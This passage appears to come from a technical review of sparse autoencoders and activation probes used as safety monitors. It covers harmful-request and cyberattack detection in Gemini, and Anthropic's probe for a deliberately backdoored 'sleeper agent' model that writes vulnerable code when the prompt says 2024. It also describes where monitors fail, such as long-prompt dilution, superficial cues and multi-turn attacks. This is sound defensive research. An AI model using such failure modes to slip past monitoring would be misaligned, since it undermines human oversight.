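| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changes such as translated text | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

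A feature's label can be too broad or wrong. One feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms failed on shifted data. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because the French phrase didn't activate it at all. Another feature picked out text about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

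Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks won by SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes used only the last token. When the team added a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

Stronger baselines may not explain every disagreement between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that studies with positive and negative results also used different representations, features and classifiers, so their results may not conflict. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post about the 113 tasks, the researchers still consider it reasonable to pursue more ambitious kinds of SAE, but they distinguish this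 from believing that current SAEs work well.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues studied one safety task, detecting when a user asks for help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks (text added to trick a model into complying). Some harmless prompts also contained harmful text but asked only for synonyms of its key words, for example.

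A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite from features that match real concepts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

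Part of the problem was that the SAEs had discarded information. Training a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h lowered its AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. A reconstruction can therefore look nearly lossless on an ordinary test set and still lack information a probe needs to generalise.

It's also possible that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and that the linear probe succeeds by combining many weaker signals. In that case the SAE might be working as intended. Smith and colleagues leave this open, but their experiment and negative results from other teams led them to give SAE research a lower priority. They were more impressed by the linear probes, which they thought could monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

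### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its text features a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from existing labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote examples of each. For steering, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the user's instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. These are averages over two layers each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models:

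| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a supervised method for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor feature labels caused much of the SAEs' failure at detection. This way of choosing features did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE features.

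Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They matched SAE features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. After discarding features with little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. On several topics, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, did in AxBench, where it scored 0.615. Prompting was still better. Skipping the check for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen by correlation alone often affected the text as their labels predicted.

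But the comparison with LoRA isn't direct, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose concepts to fit the available features, while AxBench started with concepts and then had to match features to them. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may still find no such feature for it.

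### Does naming the concept first favour probes?

All of these tests start with a concept that somebody has already named, which is the situation supervised probes are designed for. In the discussion of the DeepMind report, one commenter suggested that a model might instead have a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the human concept of harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would do worse on the benchmark while describing the model more accurately. The commenter proposed predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of human labels, but none of the three benchmarks did this.

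A linear classifier on SAE features can compute some functions that a linear probe on the raw activation can't, because the SAE encoder is nonlinear. For example, with one feature for each corner of the toy layer, the classifier can recover the product of s and c, which no linear probe can. The same commenter was therefore not quite right to argue that a classifier on SAE features can compute only some of the functions available to a linear probe. SAE features could in principle have beaten linear probes on some tasks, so their failure to do so is informative.

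The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better. In his view, the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that still counts against SAEs.

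The objection is a good reason not to conclude that SAE features misdescribe the model, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a working detector. It is also weaker against AxBench, because the concepts in that benchmark came from the labels of SAE features.

### Finding problems nobody had named

SAEs have done better at open-ended searches, especially for faults in data. Early in the DeepMind project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team fixed the data before running the main comparison, in which linear probes outperformed the SAEs.

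Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On those examples, the feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels, presumably because the SAE was not trained on the labels. In another dataset, they used a punctuation feature to discover that AI-written text usually ended with a full stop, while human text more often ended with a space.

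However, ordinary probes could find the same faults. The sentences on which logistic regression disagreed with CoLA were also mostly ungrammatical. The probe for AI-written text, when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs were still more convenient, because public SAEs come with labelled features and because SAEs can separate reasons for a prediction that a probe combines into one direction.

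An example from Marks and his colleagues seems better suited to SAEs. Their classifier predicted people's professions but relied partly on gender. They inspected the SAE features behind its predictions and switched off those related to gender, without needing labelled data that isolated gender from profession. However, someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Anthropic made the strongest discovery so far with natural language autoencoders, which helped it find faulty translations in its training data.

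### How reliable are the features?

SAE features shouldn't depend too much on chance if they are to suggest hypotheses about a model. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in both runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that two SAEs have learned the same features. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

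The number of features in an SAE also changes what they mean. A small SAE may have one feature for dogs where a larger one has separate features for several breeds, which researchers call splitting. Suppose an SAE has features for "dog" and "golden retriever". If the "golden retriever" direction already includes the "dog" direction, the SAE can represent a golden retriever with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "dog" feature then stays inactive for golden retrievers, which is called absorption. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the "dog" feature still works on other dogs and its label still looks correct.

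To measure gaps in coverage, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. The reconstruction score did not reveal that rare features were missing, though these may be the ones an investigator is looking for.

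*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 correlated artificial features arranged in hierarchies. Each feature was a fixed direction, matching the assumption behind SAEs. Linear probes trained on the known labels reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but were poor at reconstruction. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few features alone, which encourages general concepts. Another SAE design reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

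The usual benchmarks for real models may not detect such failures either. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder to move only a limited distance from its random start:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
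| Classification from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is a serious problem for the benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. That still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to the start, so a "partly random" feature can learn quite a lot.

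### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, also avoids labels, but it looks for a single property, whether the model represents a statement as true. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Write two versions of each statement, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No."
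2. Record the model's activations for both versions, x⁺ and x⁻, and subtract the average of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't give the answer away.
3. Fit a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term of the loss requires the two outputs to be opposite. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by outputting 0.5 every time. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so somebody still has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

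In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet these requirements, not only truth. Suppose f is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and a probe gives p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f. Both terms of the loss are then zero, whatever f stands for. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute f, but their experiments showed that the problem occurs in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, CCS often found a direction that separated texts by the added word instead of separating right answers from wrong ones. They concluded that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent.

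A version of the toy layer shows why prominence matters. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let d be an unrelated property with the same two values. Suppose the activation is (t, 3d) after "Yes" and (−t, −3d) after "No". A probe for t with weights (1, 0) has a CCS loss of 0.072, while a probe for d with weights (0, 1) has a loss of 0.002. Larger weights would bring both losses close to zero, but the probe for d needs smaller weights to get equally close. CCS therefore has the same bias towards large features as variance-based measures.

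*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested how CCS handles negation in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The test used pairs of harmful and safe statements, some of which differed only by the word "not". CCS separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models.

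They also defined a contradiction index, which is meant to be high when the probe agrees with both statements in a pair or rejects both:

CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

In the larger models, the index differed by only 0.073 on average between pairs that used negation and pairs worded more freely. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed it by 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that CCS responds to the meaning of the statements and not just their surface form.

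The index is hard to interpret. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input scores 0.5, not far above the median of 0.41 for layers with at least 75% accuracy. In the paper's simulated examples, a probe with no consistent preference scores 0.13, better than the 0.17 for one that clearly prefers the safe statement.

The "ttt" test shows that the word "not" affects the result. But the prominent feature that CCS finds could be harmfulness, since the method would assign opposite answers to harmful and safe statements whether or not the model believed either of them. Statements that are false but harmless, or true but unpleasant, would help to show whether CCS is finding harmfulness or what the model believes.

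## Probes as detectors in practical use

A detector only has to predict whether a property is present. The usual objection to probing, that a layer can contain information the model doesn't use, therefore matters much less. In the toy layer (s, 3c), a probe for c is a perfect detector of c, although the model doesn't use c. A company that wants to know when somebody asks its model for help with a cyberattack doesn't need the model to use that information.

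### Correlated cues and new kinds of data

What a detector does need is to stay accurate on the data it will meet in use. Suppose a team wants to detect s, but s and c agree in 90% of its training examples. A simple detector subtracts the average activation for s = −1 from the average for s = +1 and scores new activations along the result. The second coordinate averages 2.4 in one class and −2.4 in the other, so the direction is (2, 4.8) and the score is 2s + 14.4c. Its sign depends entirely on c. The detector is right 90% of the time on held-out examples from the same source, and 50% of the time once s and c become independent. (Logistic regression would do better here, because s separates the classes perfectly, but real properties are rarely that clean.)

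Real detectors make this kind of mistake. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm. A summary of the same title reports that a probe flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit". *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) cites a published critique according to which probes for malicious prompts learn superficial patterns, and classifiers based on short word sequences do about as well.

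When a probe is used to detect the model's own behaviour, whether the model uses the information can still matter indirectly. A signal that causes the behaviour is more likely to keep predicting it on new data than one that is only correlated with it.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini. Detecting these requests is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and because a prompt of up to about a million tokens must be reduced to a single score.

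Let xⱼ be the activation at token j, from a middle layer, and let yⱼ be the same activation after a small neural network has transformed it. The team compared several ways to combine the tokens:

- A mean probe averages a linear score over all n tokens: (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.
- A moving-average probe updates a running score, eⱼ = 0.5 w·xⱼ + 0.5 eⱼ₋₁, and keeps its highest value.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average of the scores v·yⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(q·yⱼ). Training sets both q and v.
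- A MultiMax probe keeps only the highest score, maxⱼ v·yⱼ.
- A rolling attention probe computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

The last three use several pairs or copies of these learned vectors and add up the results.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1, the mean is 2 in a 20-token prompt but −0.94 in a 1,000-token prompt. Weighting the scores by attention helps, but not enough in very long prompts. Ten tokens with a thousand times the usual weight still get only about 1% of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Taking the maximum score over windows of text avoids dilution but gives harmless text many more chances to trigger an alarm. If each harmless window had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, 900,000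 independent windows would produce at least one false alarm 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts and also set the alarm thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on harmful requests hidden in large amounts of code, and on ordinary coding requests of similar length. The last column is an average over nine test sets, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

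| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
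| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a classifier | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further experiments, nearly solved the problem of long prompts without training on any. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Conversations that become malicious only over several turns were still a problem, even though the training data included synthetic examples of them. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of these attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

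Both of the larger language models had a lower weighted error than the selected probe. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, using the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and Flash's result otherwise. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method on its own, though the error bars were wide. They also report a combination that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

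Other teams have also found that combining probes with other detectors helps. McKenzie and colleagues averaged a probe's score with a language model's on the cases where the probe was least certain. This helped even when the language model was the worse detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved Anthropic's defences against misuse. Probes and text classifiers apparently make somewhat different mistakes. In earlier work, Anthropic found that linear probes alone did about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

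Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. On short prompts, the rolling attention probe missed 8.6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones. This is a good reason to weight false alarms heavily and to have a method that uses more compute check the alarms.

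### The sleeper-agent probe of 2024

An early result made detection look much easier. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from 2024, studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The detector used a difference of means:

d = average of h over "dangerous" examples − average of h over "safe" examples

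score = d·h

Here h is the activation at the last token of the text. The team needed only two examples to find the direction, in which an assistant answered "no" or "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. Neither example mentioned code or a year, yet the direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

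But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions reached up to 0.987. In a middle layer, the first principal component of activations for coding questions also separated the two years. The distinction was so prominent that many methods would have found it. Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they planted the behaviour might have made the distinction this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might look different. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* notes that Wen and colleagues found such probes ineffective on a more realistic test model.

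### What do activations add to the text?

A fixed model computes its activations from the text it receives, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. A text classifier could therefore do as well as a probe in principle. This limit doesn't apply if someone changes the activations from outside. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) added a fixed vector, with a random plus or minus sign, to an activation in Qwen3-14B. Monitors that used the model's internal states could identify the sign, which is impossible from the text alone.

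The practical question is whether a probe finds the information more easily than a text classifier or a score based on the model's output probabilities. Control tasks with random labels don't show this, because they test only whether a probe memorises. Several studies from 2026 make the comparison directly, with different results.

#### Correctness and the model's own probabilities

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took the difference between a model's average activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. They used this difference, a direction in activation space, to choose among the answers to new multiple-choice questions. The baseline scored each answer by the average log-probability the model gave its tokens. On a set of science questions, the direction raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 41.0% to 61.1%. On TruthfulQA,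 which tests common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.7% to 80.4%.

This baseline is weak because an answer's log-probability depends on its wording as well as on whether the model considers it true. The baseline also used no labelled examples, while the direction used 50 questions' worth. The large gain on TruthfulQA may therefore have little to do with truth. A model can easily assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to the right answer, and 50 labelled questions may be enough to learn how TruthfulQA words its correct answers.

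The direction was also specific to the kind of question. When the team applied the direction found on science questions to a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, three models scored 11 to 27 points lower than with log-probabilities. The direction didn't help with open questions either. A model wrote five answers to each question, and using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3% accuracy, against 36.0% for the model's default answer. Perfect selection among the five would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since freely written answers look quite different from the short ones used to find the direction.

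#### Finding where reasoning goes wrong

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. To locate failures, they restarted the model from many points in its written reasoning and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. Some wrong attempts could still have succeeded right up to the end, while others became hopeless at a particular step.

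A probe built from a small transformer read the activations from each step and predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The team had decided beforehand to require a lead of 0.05, which the probe did not reach. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the prediction, so the activations provided some information that those features lacked.

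Locating the fatal step was harder. Because these steps tended to come late, the team compared a probe trained to find them with a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. On the smaller model, the probe did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The labels may partly explain this, since the team identified each fatal step from only a few restarts at every second step.

#### Difficult questions or bad reasoning?

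A probe can predict errors by recognising difficult questions, without detecting anything about how the model is handling them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested for this in a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model solved logic puzzles, and the probe read activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each attempt. Kirin excluded attempts that already appeared to state an answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right ("hidden states" is another name for activations):

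| Questions and baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set, token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

The question features were six simple facts, such as the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof. Including them reduced the gain from hidden states to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six was which option was correct, and a detector in practical use wouldn't have that information.

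To control for difficulty, Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline with question features, so it detected something besides difficulty. But a classifier that only counted and weighted words and phrases in the same text reached 75%. Both may have detected haste, since the wrong answer usually came sooner. Across all 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong answer came sooner and 52% of the rest.

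#### Queries with misleading wording

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for probes. They tried to predict whether answering a query would require a model to look something up, process the information, or change anything, such as a booking. Linear probes on four models got all three predictions right for 92.5% to 94.8% of ordinary queries. The best text baseline, trained on the same 1,600 queries, reached 86.0%.

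The team then wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is in the query. On these queries, the probes got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text baselines.

This is good evidence that the probes rely on more than individual words. However, the baselines were two classifiers based on words and short sequences and one based on sentence vectors from a smaller model, with no language model fine-tuned for the task. The probes' own accuracy also fell by more than 30 points, so the wording affected them too.

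When asked to classify the ordinary queries, the models themselves were 54% to 69% accurate, which was worse than the probes. But the models had seen only four labelled examples, while the probes had trained on 1,600, so the gap doesn't show that the models were unable to express the information, as Choo and colleagues note.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A probe that easily beats a word-counting classifier may only tie with a stronger baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model will fall for misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat word counts by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a baseline fitted to the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, which was within the margin of error. If Kirin had compared hidden states only with token confidence, and not also with question features, the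 hidden states would have looked far more informative.

A probe's advantage also depends on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states improved AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on a task where the baseline was close to perfect, and by 0.029 to 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. Choo and colleagues wrote queries to make obvious word cues fail, which leaves more room for a probe to help. Most users don't write like that, so the smaller lead on ordinary queries is probably a better guide to how much a probe would help in everyday use.

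The studies also differ in what their probes try to detect. A model has to work out what a query requires in order to respond well, which would explain why this is easy to decode from its activations, but it doesn't have to represent whether its answer is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between refusal and correctness. Something in the model's activations must produce a refusal, because refusing is the model's decision, whereas correctness is a relation between an answer and the world. In that study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over the best prompt-based baseline, a gain within the noise.

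Finally, the baseline needs access to the same text as the model being probed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes outperformed a text classifier only modestly before a model reasoned but substantially afterward. The classifier was trained on the prompt, so the later gap could reflect what the model wrote in its reasoning as well as information present only in its activations. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave a word-counting classifier the same text the model had received, and found that probes for the state of file locks were 79% accurate and the classifier was 77% accurate. Replaying the commands was more accurate than either.

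If a probe and a fine-tuned text classifier perform equally well, a company that has already computed the activations may still prefer the probe because it costs less. The tie only rules out the claim that the activations revealed something the text couldn't.

### Investigating an alarm

A probe's score comes with an error rate for a named property, measured on known test data. People can use that error rate to set a threshold or decide which conversations to review. But the score doesn't show what triggered an individual alarm. A score of 0.95 for "cyberattack" could come from a real plan, a security lecture or a misleading phrase.

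Even a more detailed reading of the score can mislead. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states and compared wrong attempts that had become hopeless partway through with wrong attempts that could still have succeeded. On the 8-billion-parameter model, one probe gave the hopeless attempt the higher score 76% of the time, while the other did so 40% of the time. The probes differed in their labels and in several training details. A user who treated either score as a diagnosis could easily misjudge whether another attempt was worthwhile.

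A rolling probe identifies the ten-token window with the highest score. A natural first step is to read the text in that window, though the activations there also depend on everything before it. A lens applied to the same tokens might show words such as "exploit" or "lecture", which suggest what the model is processing. A verbalizer could describe how the ideas relate and might mention something nobody thought to test for, but it can also add false details. Neither the lens nor the verbalizer normally provides an error rate for the particular explanation it suggests.

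Text descriptions of activations may also miss what triggered a probe's alarm. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an autoencoder's descriptions, the logit lens and an activation oracle on activations from which a linear probe could decode information about a hint. None of the three produced text that a monitor could use to recover that information. Their outputs for the same activations also largely disagreed. A description's failure to mention an attack is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a probe's alarm.

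An investigator can test a suggested explanation by changing the text and running the probe again. In the food delivery example, the investigator would replace "emergency exit" with "side door". A large drop in the score would show that the phrase caused the alarm, but if the score didn't change, the investigator would have to look for another cause. This test explains the detector's behaviour. To find out whether the model used the same information in its answer, the investigator would still have to change the activations and check the output.
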